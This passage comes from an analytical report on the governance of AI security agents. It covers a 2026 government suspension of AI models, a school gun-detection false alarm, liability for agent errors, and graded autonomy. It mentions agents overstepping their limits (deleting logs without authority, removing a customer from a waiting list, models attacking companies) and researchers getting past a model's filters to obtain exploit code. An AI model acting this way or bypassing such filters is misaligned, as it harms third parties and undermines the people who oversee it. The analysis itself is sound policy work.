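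On Friday 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

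| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released for general use | Released to selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| 26 June | Still off | Government approves its return to some US organisations |
| 30 June | Government lifts export controls | Government lifts export controls |
| 1 July | Available again worldwide | Anthropic announces restored access, after saying the day before that it was still arranging access for other partners |

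Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the first users to regain access to Mythos 5 were around 100 organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. They had waited two weeks, while Fable 5's users waited nearly three weeks.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's filters. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that weaker models, including some from competitors, found the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the dispute is over its own product. It also says the government's letter gave no details of the concern, so the government's side is hard to assess.

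Security teams could still use Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, citing Bloomberg, reports that several companies also kept an older preview version of Mythos. Cisco and the security firm Dragos confirmed that they had it. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was among the Glasswing members that lost access.

Camille Stewart Gloster, a former US deputy national cyber director, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that the suspension mainly interrupted searches for flaws and tests of defensive methods. She warned that defenders had limited time to prepare before attackers made full use of such models. On 14 June, more than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to the government, saying its action had "taken the best models away from defenders".

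It is hard to say how much harm this did. Bloomberg Government names no company that suffered a break-in because of it. Verizon found that organisations were already slow to fix known flaws, so a pause of under three weeks in finding new ones may have changed little. Anthropic says weaker models can find the same flaws Amazon reported, which would mean defenders lost little. It also says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model, which would mean they lost more and the government had more reason to worry. Both claims may be true, because the first covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

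The loss could disrupt an autonomous agent more abruptly. If the wholesaler's agent had run on Fable 5, it would have lost its model without warning on a Friday evening. The agent might then stop investigating alerts, or its software might switch to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that remained available. The company may never have tested Opus 4.8 in that job. Some models made wrong containments much more often than others in Barnes's simulation, so switching may also change how often the agent shuts down the wrong thing. There is no report that this happened to a defensive agent in June.

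In *When AI Agents Attack*, published by the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) treat the order as evidence that a state can abruptly change who has access to these models, whatever the developer has decided. The paper, published on 6 July, describes the suspension as still in force, although it had ended on 1 July. That mistake doesn't weaken the argument much, since the same government decided when access would return. Csernatoni and Pawlak worry most about Europe, which relies on US models and cannot control the policies that govern them. ENISA's loss of access is an example.

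The return was conditional. According to 9to5Mac, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence after it agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

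About two weeks later, the filters blocked requests from Hugging Face's responders. The stricter classifier may have contributed to Fable 5's refusals, though a log full of attack commands would probably have triggered the original filters too. Customers can therefore depend on a government even when a model is available, because officials can influence what the supplier lets the model do.

An order limited to foreigners would cause different problems if a supplier could enforce it exactly. A company that hands its night shift to analysts in another country might lose access to the model every night. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on their AI users' nationality.

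### A cancelled alarm in Baltimore County

The school system in Baltimore County, Maryland, uses software from Omnilert to look for guns in images from about 9,500 cameras. The software only raises alarms, and people decide whether to call the police. On 20 October 2025, the software flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old at Kenwood High School who was holding a crisp packet.

The Baltimore Banner gives the school officials' timeline. The alert went out at 7.04 p.m., and safety staff reviewed and cancelled it by 7.06. At 7.17 the principal, who didn't know about the cancellation, reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer who works with the school. It was after school hours, so the officer called the local police station. At 7.23, police arrived in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Allen said in WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate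 based on color* that about eight police cars came and officers pointed guns at him.

The review was quick and correct, but it didn't stop the response. The software had sent the alert to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department, and the cancellation followed in a text message. The principal opened the alert's link and enlarged the image on a phone, which the state's inspector general for education said could cause a user to miss the text. The principal also tried to reach the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

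The warning also lost its uncertainty as people passed it on. Omnilert had flagged a possible gun for people to check, but the patrol officers received a report of a person with a weapon. The resource officer could reasonably have assumed that the principal had checked with the safety staff, and the police station could have assumed that the resource officer had done so, but the published accounts don't record what either thought. County councilman Izzy Patoka told The Baltimore Sun (2025) that the police were "caught in the middle" and called the incident a complete failure of the AI system. The timeline doesn't support that description, because people had corrected the software's mistake 17 minutes before the police arrived.

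Sending an alert to more people makes it more likely that someone will recognise a real gun, but also that someone will call the police about a false alarm that has already been cancelled. If the system sent 3,000 false alerts to 15 people each, and each recipient had a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing the cancellation and calling the police for each alert, there would be four or five needless police responses on average. The true rates are unknown, but the school system has received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police.

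One remedy would be to hold every alert until the safety staff confirm it. In this case that would have taken about two minutes, which could matter a great deal if the gun were real. Alternatively, the image behind the link could show whether reviewers have cancelled the alert, without delaying anyone. The inspector general recommended that all staff use Omnilert's app so that they see alerts in the same format, that the schools reconsider how many people receive them, and that training take place twice a year. Investigators could not confirm who had attended the original training because they received no attendance records.

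Allen's grandfather suspects that race played a part, since Allen is Black. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software doesn't consider race and responded to the position of Allen's hand. That shows only that race was not an input. Comparing false alarm rates among pupils with different skin colours would be a better test of the software, but it wouldn't test the principal's decision to call for help, which the grandfather also questions.

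This sequence could also occur among security agents that share warnings. At 3.01 the wholesaler's agent might warn other companies that the backup provider's address is a suspected criminal server, and at 3.05 the analyst might clear it. The agents of any company that doesn't receive the correction may block the provider all night. Software won't miss a message through distraction, as a person can, but somebody still has to design a cancellation that other companies' agents can recognise.

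### A second supplier

A contract with a second supplier helps when the first has an outage, raises its prices or changes its rules, and it would have helped an Anthropic customer in June. It helped Hugging Face less, because filters at more than one supplier blocked its responders for the same reason.

Two suppliers may also depend on the same government. DW reports that the United States asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. If two suppliers were each unavailable for 19 days a year for unrelated reasons, a customer would lose both at the same time for about one day a year on average. If half of each supplier's lost days came from a shared cause, such as a government order, the customer would lose both for about ten days.

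A supplier in another country reduces that overlap but is subject to a different government, which may have its own reasons to cut off access. A second supplier also costs money before anyone needs it. The customer has to connect it to the same tools, test it on the same incidents and repeat the work when either supplier changes its model, because an untested second model is a weak safeguard for an agent that can disconnect servers.

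### A model the organisation runs itself

Hugging Face advises defenders to vet a capable model before an incident and have it ready on their own servers. A supplier cannot withdraw a model that an organisation has already downloaded, or read the data the model analyses, which may include working passwords from attack logs. Anthropic required customer data for Fable 5 to be retained for 30 days. PromptArmor, a security company, says many organisations would find such terms unacceptable for incident response even if the filters let their requests through.

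The hardware is expensive. Forkast reports that GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the model. At half a byte each, they would fill about 370 gigabytes of memory, many times what an ordinary office computer has. One reader of Hugging Face's post claimed that four desktop AI machines could run the model, and another asked whether a 27-billion-parameter model would be good enough. A small firm could find out by testing the smaller model on the log of an old incident.

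A customer that runs a model locally also has to secure it, update it and check where it came from, which the supplier would otherwise do. PromptArmor warns that self-hosted models may contain backdoors, which are hidden ways for someone else to influence them. If thousands of organisations keep the same open model for emergencies, they will all share its flaws. An intruder who reaches the server may also find a capable model there that answers questions about attacks.

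The wider misuse risk depends on whether the model is already public. Hugging Face's download of GLM-5.2 didn't add to that risk, because criminals could already download the model themselves. Publishing a stronger model without filters would add to it, because criminals could download that model too and nobody could recall the copies.

This distinction matters for the demand by Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, that all defenders have more powerful models "without restrictions, especially open ones". His company has a commercial interest in open models. In CNA's report, Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London argues that restricting defenders puts them at a disadvantage while attackers have capable models anyway. Olejnik's argument is strong for abilities that open models already have, since a filter on a commercial model does little to keep those from attackers, but weaker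 for abilities that only the restricted models have. Hugging Face itself says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Baird, told CNA that suppliers should keep their safeguards but control access more selectively. Trusted access programmes do this by verifying defenders and relaxing the filters for them, but a criminal could misuse that access by stealing an approved user's account. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic's programme did not cover Fable 5, and the models it did cover still refused some users' requests.

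Verified access and local models may both favour large organisations. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, predicts that the effect of advanced AI on systemic cyber risk will depend partly on who has access to the best tools and the computing power to run them. A rural hospital may have neither the servers for a large model nor anyone to apply for verified access. Aspen Digital criticises the US government for prioritising restrictions on models over help for critical infrastructure operators that need it.

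### Practising without the system

People can keep working when a supplier or a government withdraws a model, but some tasks take them longer. One analyst spending a minute on each of Hugging Face's 17,000 events would need about 283 hours, or seven working weeks, to read them all. A team would group similar events and finish sooner, which is consistent with Hugging Face's estimate of days. Containment is often simpler, because someone with the right access can disconnect a server in minutes if they know which one it is and what depends on it.

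A drill should cover taking action as well as analysis. The team could cut off the agent's model and check who notices, who is allowed to disconnect a server and who can restore it. Four half-day drills a year for ten people would take 160 person-hours. Keeping the agent watching in the background, ready to resume if a real attack began, would make the drills less risky. The practice would also slow the loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

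The Kenwood case suggests adding a false alarm to the drill. A reviewer would cancel the alarm, and the organisers would then ask everyone who had received it, including outside partners, what they believed was happening. The safety staff at Kenwood judged the image correctly, so training people to recognise a threat would not have helped there.

A small business without a security team can still practise doing its ordinary work by hand. If the wholesaler prints the next day's orders every evening, the warehouse can keep packing after a mistaken disconnection. Suppose this cuts the cost of a mistake from $10,000 to $2,000. With $490,000 at stake in a real attack, disconnecting becomes worthwhile when the probability of an attack is about 0.4 per cent, rather than 2 per cent. The company can then tolerate an agent that acts on weaker evidence, and it can keep working for a morning if the agent's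 model becomes unavailable.

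## Legal and policy documents: who answers and how much authority an agent may hold

Printing tomorrow's orders reduces the harm a mistaken disconnection does to the wholesaler, but someone still has to bear the remaining harm. If that person is an outsider, such as a hospital patient, they will want an explanation and perhaps compensation. An accountability gap exists when harm occurs and nobody can properly be made to explain it, repair it or pay for it. One of these duties can be met without the others. For example, an insurer may pay for a mistake that nobody ever explains.

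### Blame when nobody chose the action

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that it would be unjust to blame the maker or operator of a learning machine for what it does. We blame them when an ordinary machine does harm because they can know what it will do and can control it, but nobody can fully predict a machine that changes its own behaviour through learning. In his view, society must either give up such machines or accept some harm for which nobody is responsible.

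The operator is arguably responsible for an agent's mistakes because it chose to delegate. An organisation that lets an agent disconnect servers knows that the agent will sometimes be wrong, even if it can't predict when, just as a dog's owner knows that dogs bite. According to advice published by New Business, people are accountable for the decision to deploy an agent, its access, its safeguards and the consequences.

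This reply is convincing about who should pay but less so about who is to blame. An organisation might test an agent for months, restrict its permissions and keep an analyst on call, and the agent could still cut off a hospital's supplies. The organisation should probably pay, because it benefits from the agent, but it is hard to say what it did wrong.

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996 and added that software companies claim ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for them. Agents can add more contributors to a decision. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with agencies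 from four other countries, describes a hypothetical case in which several agents jointly approve a wrong payment. Each makes a small part of the decision, and their scattered logs don't show which part went wrong.

Thompson argued that responsibility doesn't shrink as more people share it. Each person answers for what they contributed, given what they knew or should have known. This is right in principle, but applying it requires a record of who did what.

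Blame can also fall wrongly on a person who had little control over what happened. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447. An analyst who has 32 seconds to approve each of an agent's requests is in a similar position.

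But the person nearest to an accident is sometimes at fault, and we can't tell from a few famous cases how often blame is misplaced. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and also criticised Uber's safety culture. The driver was careless, but Uber had created a job in which carelessness was likely. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

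### A hospital loses its scanner dye

Suppose a hospital buys the dye for its scanners from a small company, which moves its ordering software to new servers one Friday. That night, the hospital's security agent detects the company's account connecting from an unknown address. It classifies the account as compromised, disables it and blocks the company. No dye arrives on Monday, so the hospital cancels 200 scans and loses $600,000. Doctors find one patient's tumour two months late, and the dye company loses $40,000 in sales.

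The patients would probably turn first to the hospital, which operates the agent. Hospitals generally owe patients reasonable care, but patients usually get no compensation for a cancelled appointment that causes no injury. The patient with the tumour has a better claim, but would normally have to prove that the hospital was careless and that the two-month delay harmed them. The hospital would reply that it used a reputable product with the recommended settings. To challenge that, the patient's lawyer would need to know what evidence the agent had and whether it had made similar mistakes before. If the log contains only "account disabled, suspected compromise", the lawyer may be unable to take the claim further.

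The dye company faces a different obstacle, because American and English courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses caused by carelessness unless a contract or special relationship provides for it. The company's contract with the hospital may not guarantee any orders.

The hospital could claim against the security company that sold it the agent. But Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who also runs a security company, told Security Management in 2024 that most contracts with security suppliers exclude or cap such damages. Suppose the hospital pays the company $80,000 a year and the contract caps damages at one year's fees. Even if the hospital won, it would be $520,000 short. The security company would pay less than a seventh of the loss, though it may have chosen the agent's default settings. Courts in some places set a cap aside for gross negligence (extreme carelessness), but one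 false positive is weak evidence of that.

A claim against the model's developer is harder still. The hospital has no contract with the developer, which can argue that the security company chose the agent's instructions and tools. Rerunning the incident may not resolve the dispute, because an agent can act differently even when its prompt appears identical, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn. The developer may also have withdrawn that version of the model.

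The hospital's insurer might pay, but it could argue that the policy covers only attacks and breakdowns, and that here there was no attack and the software worked as designed. Insurers already dispute similar claims. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that United Airlines' insurer denies owing anything for the 2024 outage, arguing that third parties have already fully compensated the airline. If the hospital's insurer did pay, it could usually take over the hospital's claim against the security company, but the same cap would limit what it could recover.

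Under these terms, the hospital and the dye company could end up bearing most of their own losses, and most patients would get a new appointment without an explanation. A hospital with enough bargaining power could demand a higher liability cap for wrongful containment and a duty to keep detailed logs and hand them over.

### Delta's claim against CrowdStrike

Delta Air Lines' suit over the faulty July 2024 update tests several of these steps. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026) reports that Delta cancelled an estimated 7,000 flights in five days, compared with about 1,500 at United. Delta puts its losses at more than $500 million.

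Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a legal note in its annual report, lists claims including breach of contract, gross negligence, computer trespass, fraud and product defect. According to ch-aviation, CrowdStrike argues that the subscription contract authorised it to access and update Delta's systems, and that Georgia law doesn't permit Delta's claims outside the contract. In August 2024, CrowdStrike's lawyers had written that the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions, which would be less than 2 per cent of Delta's stated loss.

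Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled that Delta could try to prove CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. Delta's trespass claim also survived. Reports conflict on the other claims. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* says that Ellerbe dismissed the claims of fraud, product liability and deceptive practices, and that the ruling suggests a cap on damages. ch-aviation says that the only two claims dropped were ones Delta had withdrawn, and that the judge thought the fraud allegations deserved further review.

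Either way, the ruling does not establish fault, because at that stage a Georgia court can dismiss a complaint only if it is certain that no claim could succeed. In March 2026, the companies were still collecting evidence from each other. In June, the Atlanta newspaper described their suits against each other as pending, so nearly two years after the outage no court had decided who should pay.

Passengers are closer to the hospital's patients, since they had no contract with CrowdStrike. A federal court dismissed their proposed class action against the company in June 2025, and they appealed. *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit* (Curley, 2026) reports that a passenger asked the US Supreme Court in September 2026 to hear his case against CrowdStrike. He wants the Court to settle a disagreement among appeals courts over the Airline Deregulation Act, which limits state-law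 claims about airlines' services.

Passengers have had slightly more success against Delta, the operator. *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reports that a federal judge revived some of their claims in January 2026. The US Department of Transportation closed its own investigation after finding that Delta had paid refunds promptly. The airline law would not apply to patients' claims, so the comparison shows only that people without a contract can struggle to hold a security supplier liable.

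CrowdStrike has borne some of the costs itself. Its legal note records about $178 million in incident-related expenses over two financial years, after insurance, which is roughly a third of the loss that Delta alone claims. The figure includes nothing for settlement offers to customers, which the company describes as immaterial and says are fully covered by insurance.

The hospital would find it harder than Delta to prove what went wrong, because CrowdStrike published a detailed explanation of its fault and the same file crashed millions of computers, whereas the agent made its decision once, in one hospital. Delta's trespass claim may be the more useful precedent. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike secretly changed how it delivered updates, and the judge found its allegations of unauthorised access sufficient for the claim to proceed. If an agent did something its owner's settings forbade, the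 owner could try a similar argument.

### What European law adds

The EU's AI Act contains rules on human oversight that would suit the hospital's agent, but they probably don't apply to it. Under Article 14, a high-risk AI system must allow people to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, overrule it and stop it. Other articles require automatic logs and trained supervisors with the authority to act. The high-risk list includes safety components of critical infrastructure such as electricity, water and digital networks, but recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes components whose only purpose is cybersecurity.

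That exclusion makes sense for an ordinary firewall, but it also covers an agent that can cut off a power company's suppliers. Its limits are uncertain because a recital guides interpretation but doesn't bind a court as an article does, and because an agent that also shuts down dangerous machinery has more than one purpose. An agent could separately become high-risk if an employer used it to evaluate how staff behave.

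Even where the high-risk rules apply, they start later than planned. The EU's Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to certain EU safety laws.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law, with safeguards that usually include human review. The right belongs to individuals, so the dye company can't use it, and the patients probably can't either, because the agent made no decision about them. It might help a nurse who lost a week's pay because an agent disabled her account, but probably not one who was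 locked out for ten minutes.

Adding a person to approve each decision doesn't always avoid Article 22. In a December 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it. By analogy, a security supplier's risk score might count as one if employers nearly always disable the accounts it flags.

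The new Product Liability Directive offers the most to the patient with the tumour. It covers software, including AI, in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The patient would have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it doesn't. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can't use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person. The developer of a defective model may also be liable, as the maker of a component.

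These rules address both the missing logs and the contractual cap, but only for some victims. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, with exclusions for property and data used for professional purposes. The rules don't cover the hospital's $600,000, the dye company's $40,000 or the other patients' inconvenience. The patient would also have to show that the agent was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and a manufacturer could answer that some false positives are unavoidable. A separate proposal would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

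### Acting inside other people's networks

The hospital's agent acted only on the hospital's own systems, although the effects spread outside. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access another person's computer without authorisation, or to intentionally damage one by sending it harmful code. The Act has no exception for victims who strike back. The agent may therefore block an attacker's server but may not break into it to delete stolen patient records.

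These offences are hard to apply to agents because they depend on intent. An owner who orders an agent to strike back acts intentionally, but an owner whose agent disobeys instructions by striking back may lack intent. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* stresses that OpenAI never intended its models to attack other companies in July 2026 and had taken steps to contain them. Victims of such an attack might still sue for negligence but would face the same problems of proof as the patients.

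In the summer of 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered a federally controlled programme in which authorised private companies may spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups. According to Just Security, a group qualifies as a target if it commits cyber-enabled crime against American interests and is neither part of a foreign government nor wholly directed by one. If intelligence agencies can't clearly show a link to a government, companies may assume there is none. The memorandum prohibits operations likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law.

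This presumption is risky because the link may exist even when nobody can prove it. A company could then disrupt a foreign state's operation while believing it was attacking ordinary criminals, and the state might retaliate.

The memorandum does not exclude AI agents. The Just Security article expects companies to use them and proposes realistic testing beforehand, the ability to shut an agent down, tamper-proof logs, narrower targets and stronger penalties for negligence. Officials had not yet written the detailed rules. The programme does not permit an ordinary hospital to strike back, and American approval does not make an intrusion legal in the country where the target computer is located.

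### How much authority to give

The law leaves organisations many choices about an agent's authority within their own networks. Dotterrer and colleagues argue that there is a governance gap here, because existing frameworks for cyber operations assume human decision-makers, or narrow tools under direct human supervision, and don't settle who is responsible for an autonomous action.

Official advice has started to fill the gap. NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) is joint guidance, dated 1 May 2026, from security agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). It covers language-model agents in general, not only defensive ones.

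The guidance's strictest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would seem to exclude disconnecting a server. But it also describes controls for riskier actions, and in July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. The two positions are compatible if an organisation starts with low-risk tasks and extends the agent's authority as evidence accumulates, as the agencies advise.

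The agencies want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. High-impact actions, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records, should always wait for a person's approval. For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest that several agents should agree, though this gives limited protection if the agents share the same errors.

Anna Knack and Ant Burke of the Alan Turing Institute addressed the same question in a 2024 paper on the authorised bounds of autonomous agents. Both had worked on the institute's 2023 study with CSET, which proposed a graded scale of freedom.

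An organisation can sort actions into five classes: reading data, making changes the agent can undo, sending messages outside the team, spending money and deleting. It then chooses one of five levels of autonomy for each class. At the first and lowest level, a person does the work. At the second, the agent drafts and a person acts. At the third, the agent acts after approval. At the fourth, it acts alone within set limits. At the fifth, it acts alone and a person audits the results.

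All these approaches give an agent more freedom when an action is easy to reverse and narrow in reach. The hospital might apply the principle like this:

| Action | Can the hospital undo it? | Reach | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read login records | Nothing changes, but the agent has seen private data | People in the records | Acts alone, on relevant records only |
| Isolate one office laptop | Yes, within minutes | Usually one employee | Acts alone, with human review within an hour |
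| Block the dye company | The block, but not the missed deliveries | A business and 200 patients | Waits for approval |
| Delete files | Only from a backup, if at all | Everyone who needs the files | Has no permission, but may set files aside for a person to delete |

The third row shows why reversibility needs careful definition. The agent can undo disabling the dye company's account, so a scheme based only on the software change would allow the agent to act alone. Reversibility should depend on whether the hospital can undo the consequences before anyone is harmed.

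An outsider may also lose something that the agent can't give back. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed an AI assistant that had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes for its user. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval and could not undo the removal.

Organisations can sometimes grant an agent more autonomy by first making its actions more reversible, for example by having it disable an unused firewall rule instead of deleting it. The joint guidance gives an example of what may happen otherwise. Someone asks an agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, although the person asking has no authority over them. The agencies therefore want a person to review any request to delete logs, and agents to have no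 write access to the logs.

### Approval and delay

The main objection to requiring human approval is that it brings back the delay that autonomy was supposed to remove. Slankamenac, the architect at Dariel, makes this point in IT-Online, where he describes a fully automated investigation followed by a response that still waits for one person. He wants people to set the policy in advance and approve only the few decisions with serious consequences.

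This reply holds when serious actions are rare. If only 20 of an agent's 1,000 daily actions need approval, five-minute reviews take 100 minutes a day instead of the 83 hours needed to review all 1,000, and the person on call has time to read the evidence properly.

But some of the actions with the widest effects are also the most urgent. If criminals are encrypting files on ten servers, waiting five minutes to disconnect the servers could be disastrous. The hospital's managers can approve disconnection in advance for a specific condition, such as rapid encryption on several servers at once. The agent then acts immediately on a decision that people made when they had time to think, much as with a playbook.

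In less certain cases, the agent can take a smaller step while it waits for an analyst. It could hold the dye company's new connections for 30 minutes, telephone the analyst on call and continue accepting orders by another route. The managers must also decide what happens if nobody answers. Letting the hold expire protects the deliveries but may let an intruder back in, so the right default depends on whether disrupted deliveries or an intrusion would do more harm.

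### Names and logs

Under the joint guidance, organisations should clearly assign responsibility for errors. For each task, the hospital could name a person who owns the agent, one who approves serious actions and one who can reverse them, with a substitute for each. It could also set an expiry date for every grant of autonomy, and review the grant early if staff have to undo two actions in a quarter.

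Naming people could create the crumple zones that Elish describes if the hospital blames the analyst who approved a request at 3 a.m. but never questions the manager who cut the night shift. The named owner therefore needs the power to reduce the agent's authority and enough staff to check its work. New Business similarly calls for responsible people to have the power and incentive to intervene.

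For the hospital case, a useful log would record the evidence the agent saw, the version of the model, the rule that allowed the block, any approval, and when the block was reversed. The agencies admit that good logs are hard to produce. Agents generate large amounts of repetitive text, and their tools may act outside the monitored system. A model's written explanation doesn't prove why it acted, so the log should also keep the underlying evidence.

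### Does graded authority work?

There is little direct evidence that any of these schemes reduces harm. Geyer and Schwab (2026), in *Risk-aware autonomous defence with generative AI*, built an agent that interprets incidents, chooses among an organisation's risk policies and writes code to contain the threat. On a small industrial test network with replayed events, the agent took less than a minute to contain port scans, which intruders use to look for ways into a network, and less than ten minutes to deal with a harmless stand-in for malicious software.

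This shows that an agent can respond quickly while following a risk policy, but not that the policy prevented mistakes. Geyer and Schwab also raise the problem of "creative interpretation of vague policies". If the hospital's policy required the agent to disconnect partners that behave unusually, the agent could block the dye company without breaking any rule.

The Five Eyes agencies base their advice on established security practice and imagined scenarios, and concede that current methods make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". Dotterrer and colleagues point out that good rules require experience with deployed agents, but organisations hesitate to deploy agents they don't trust, so that experience may be slow to accumulate. A test by Nyberg and colleagues offers indirect evidence for some limits on agents' authority, because the automated defenders did most of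 their damage by shutting down or blocking machines unnecessarily.

Researchers could test graded authority by replaying the same attacks and harmless events to an agent under three arrangements, in which it acts freely, needs approval for every action, or needs approval only for serious actions. They would measure the damage from attacks, the number of wrongful disconnections and the hours reviewers spent. If graded authority cut wrongful disconnections from 10 to 5 per cent of harmless events, they would need about 435 harmless events under each arrangement for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.
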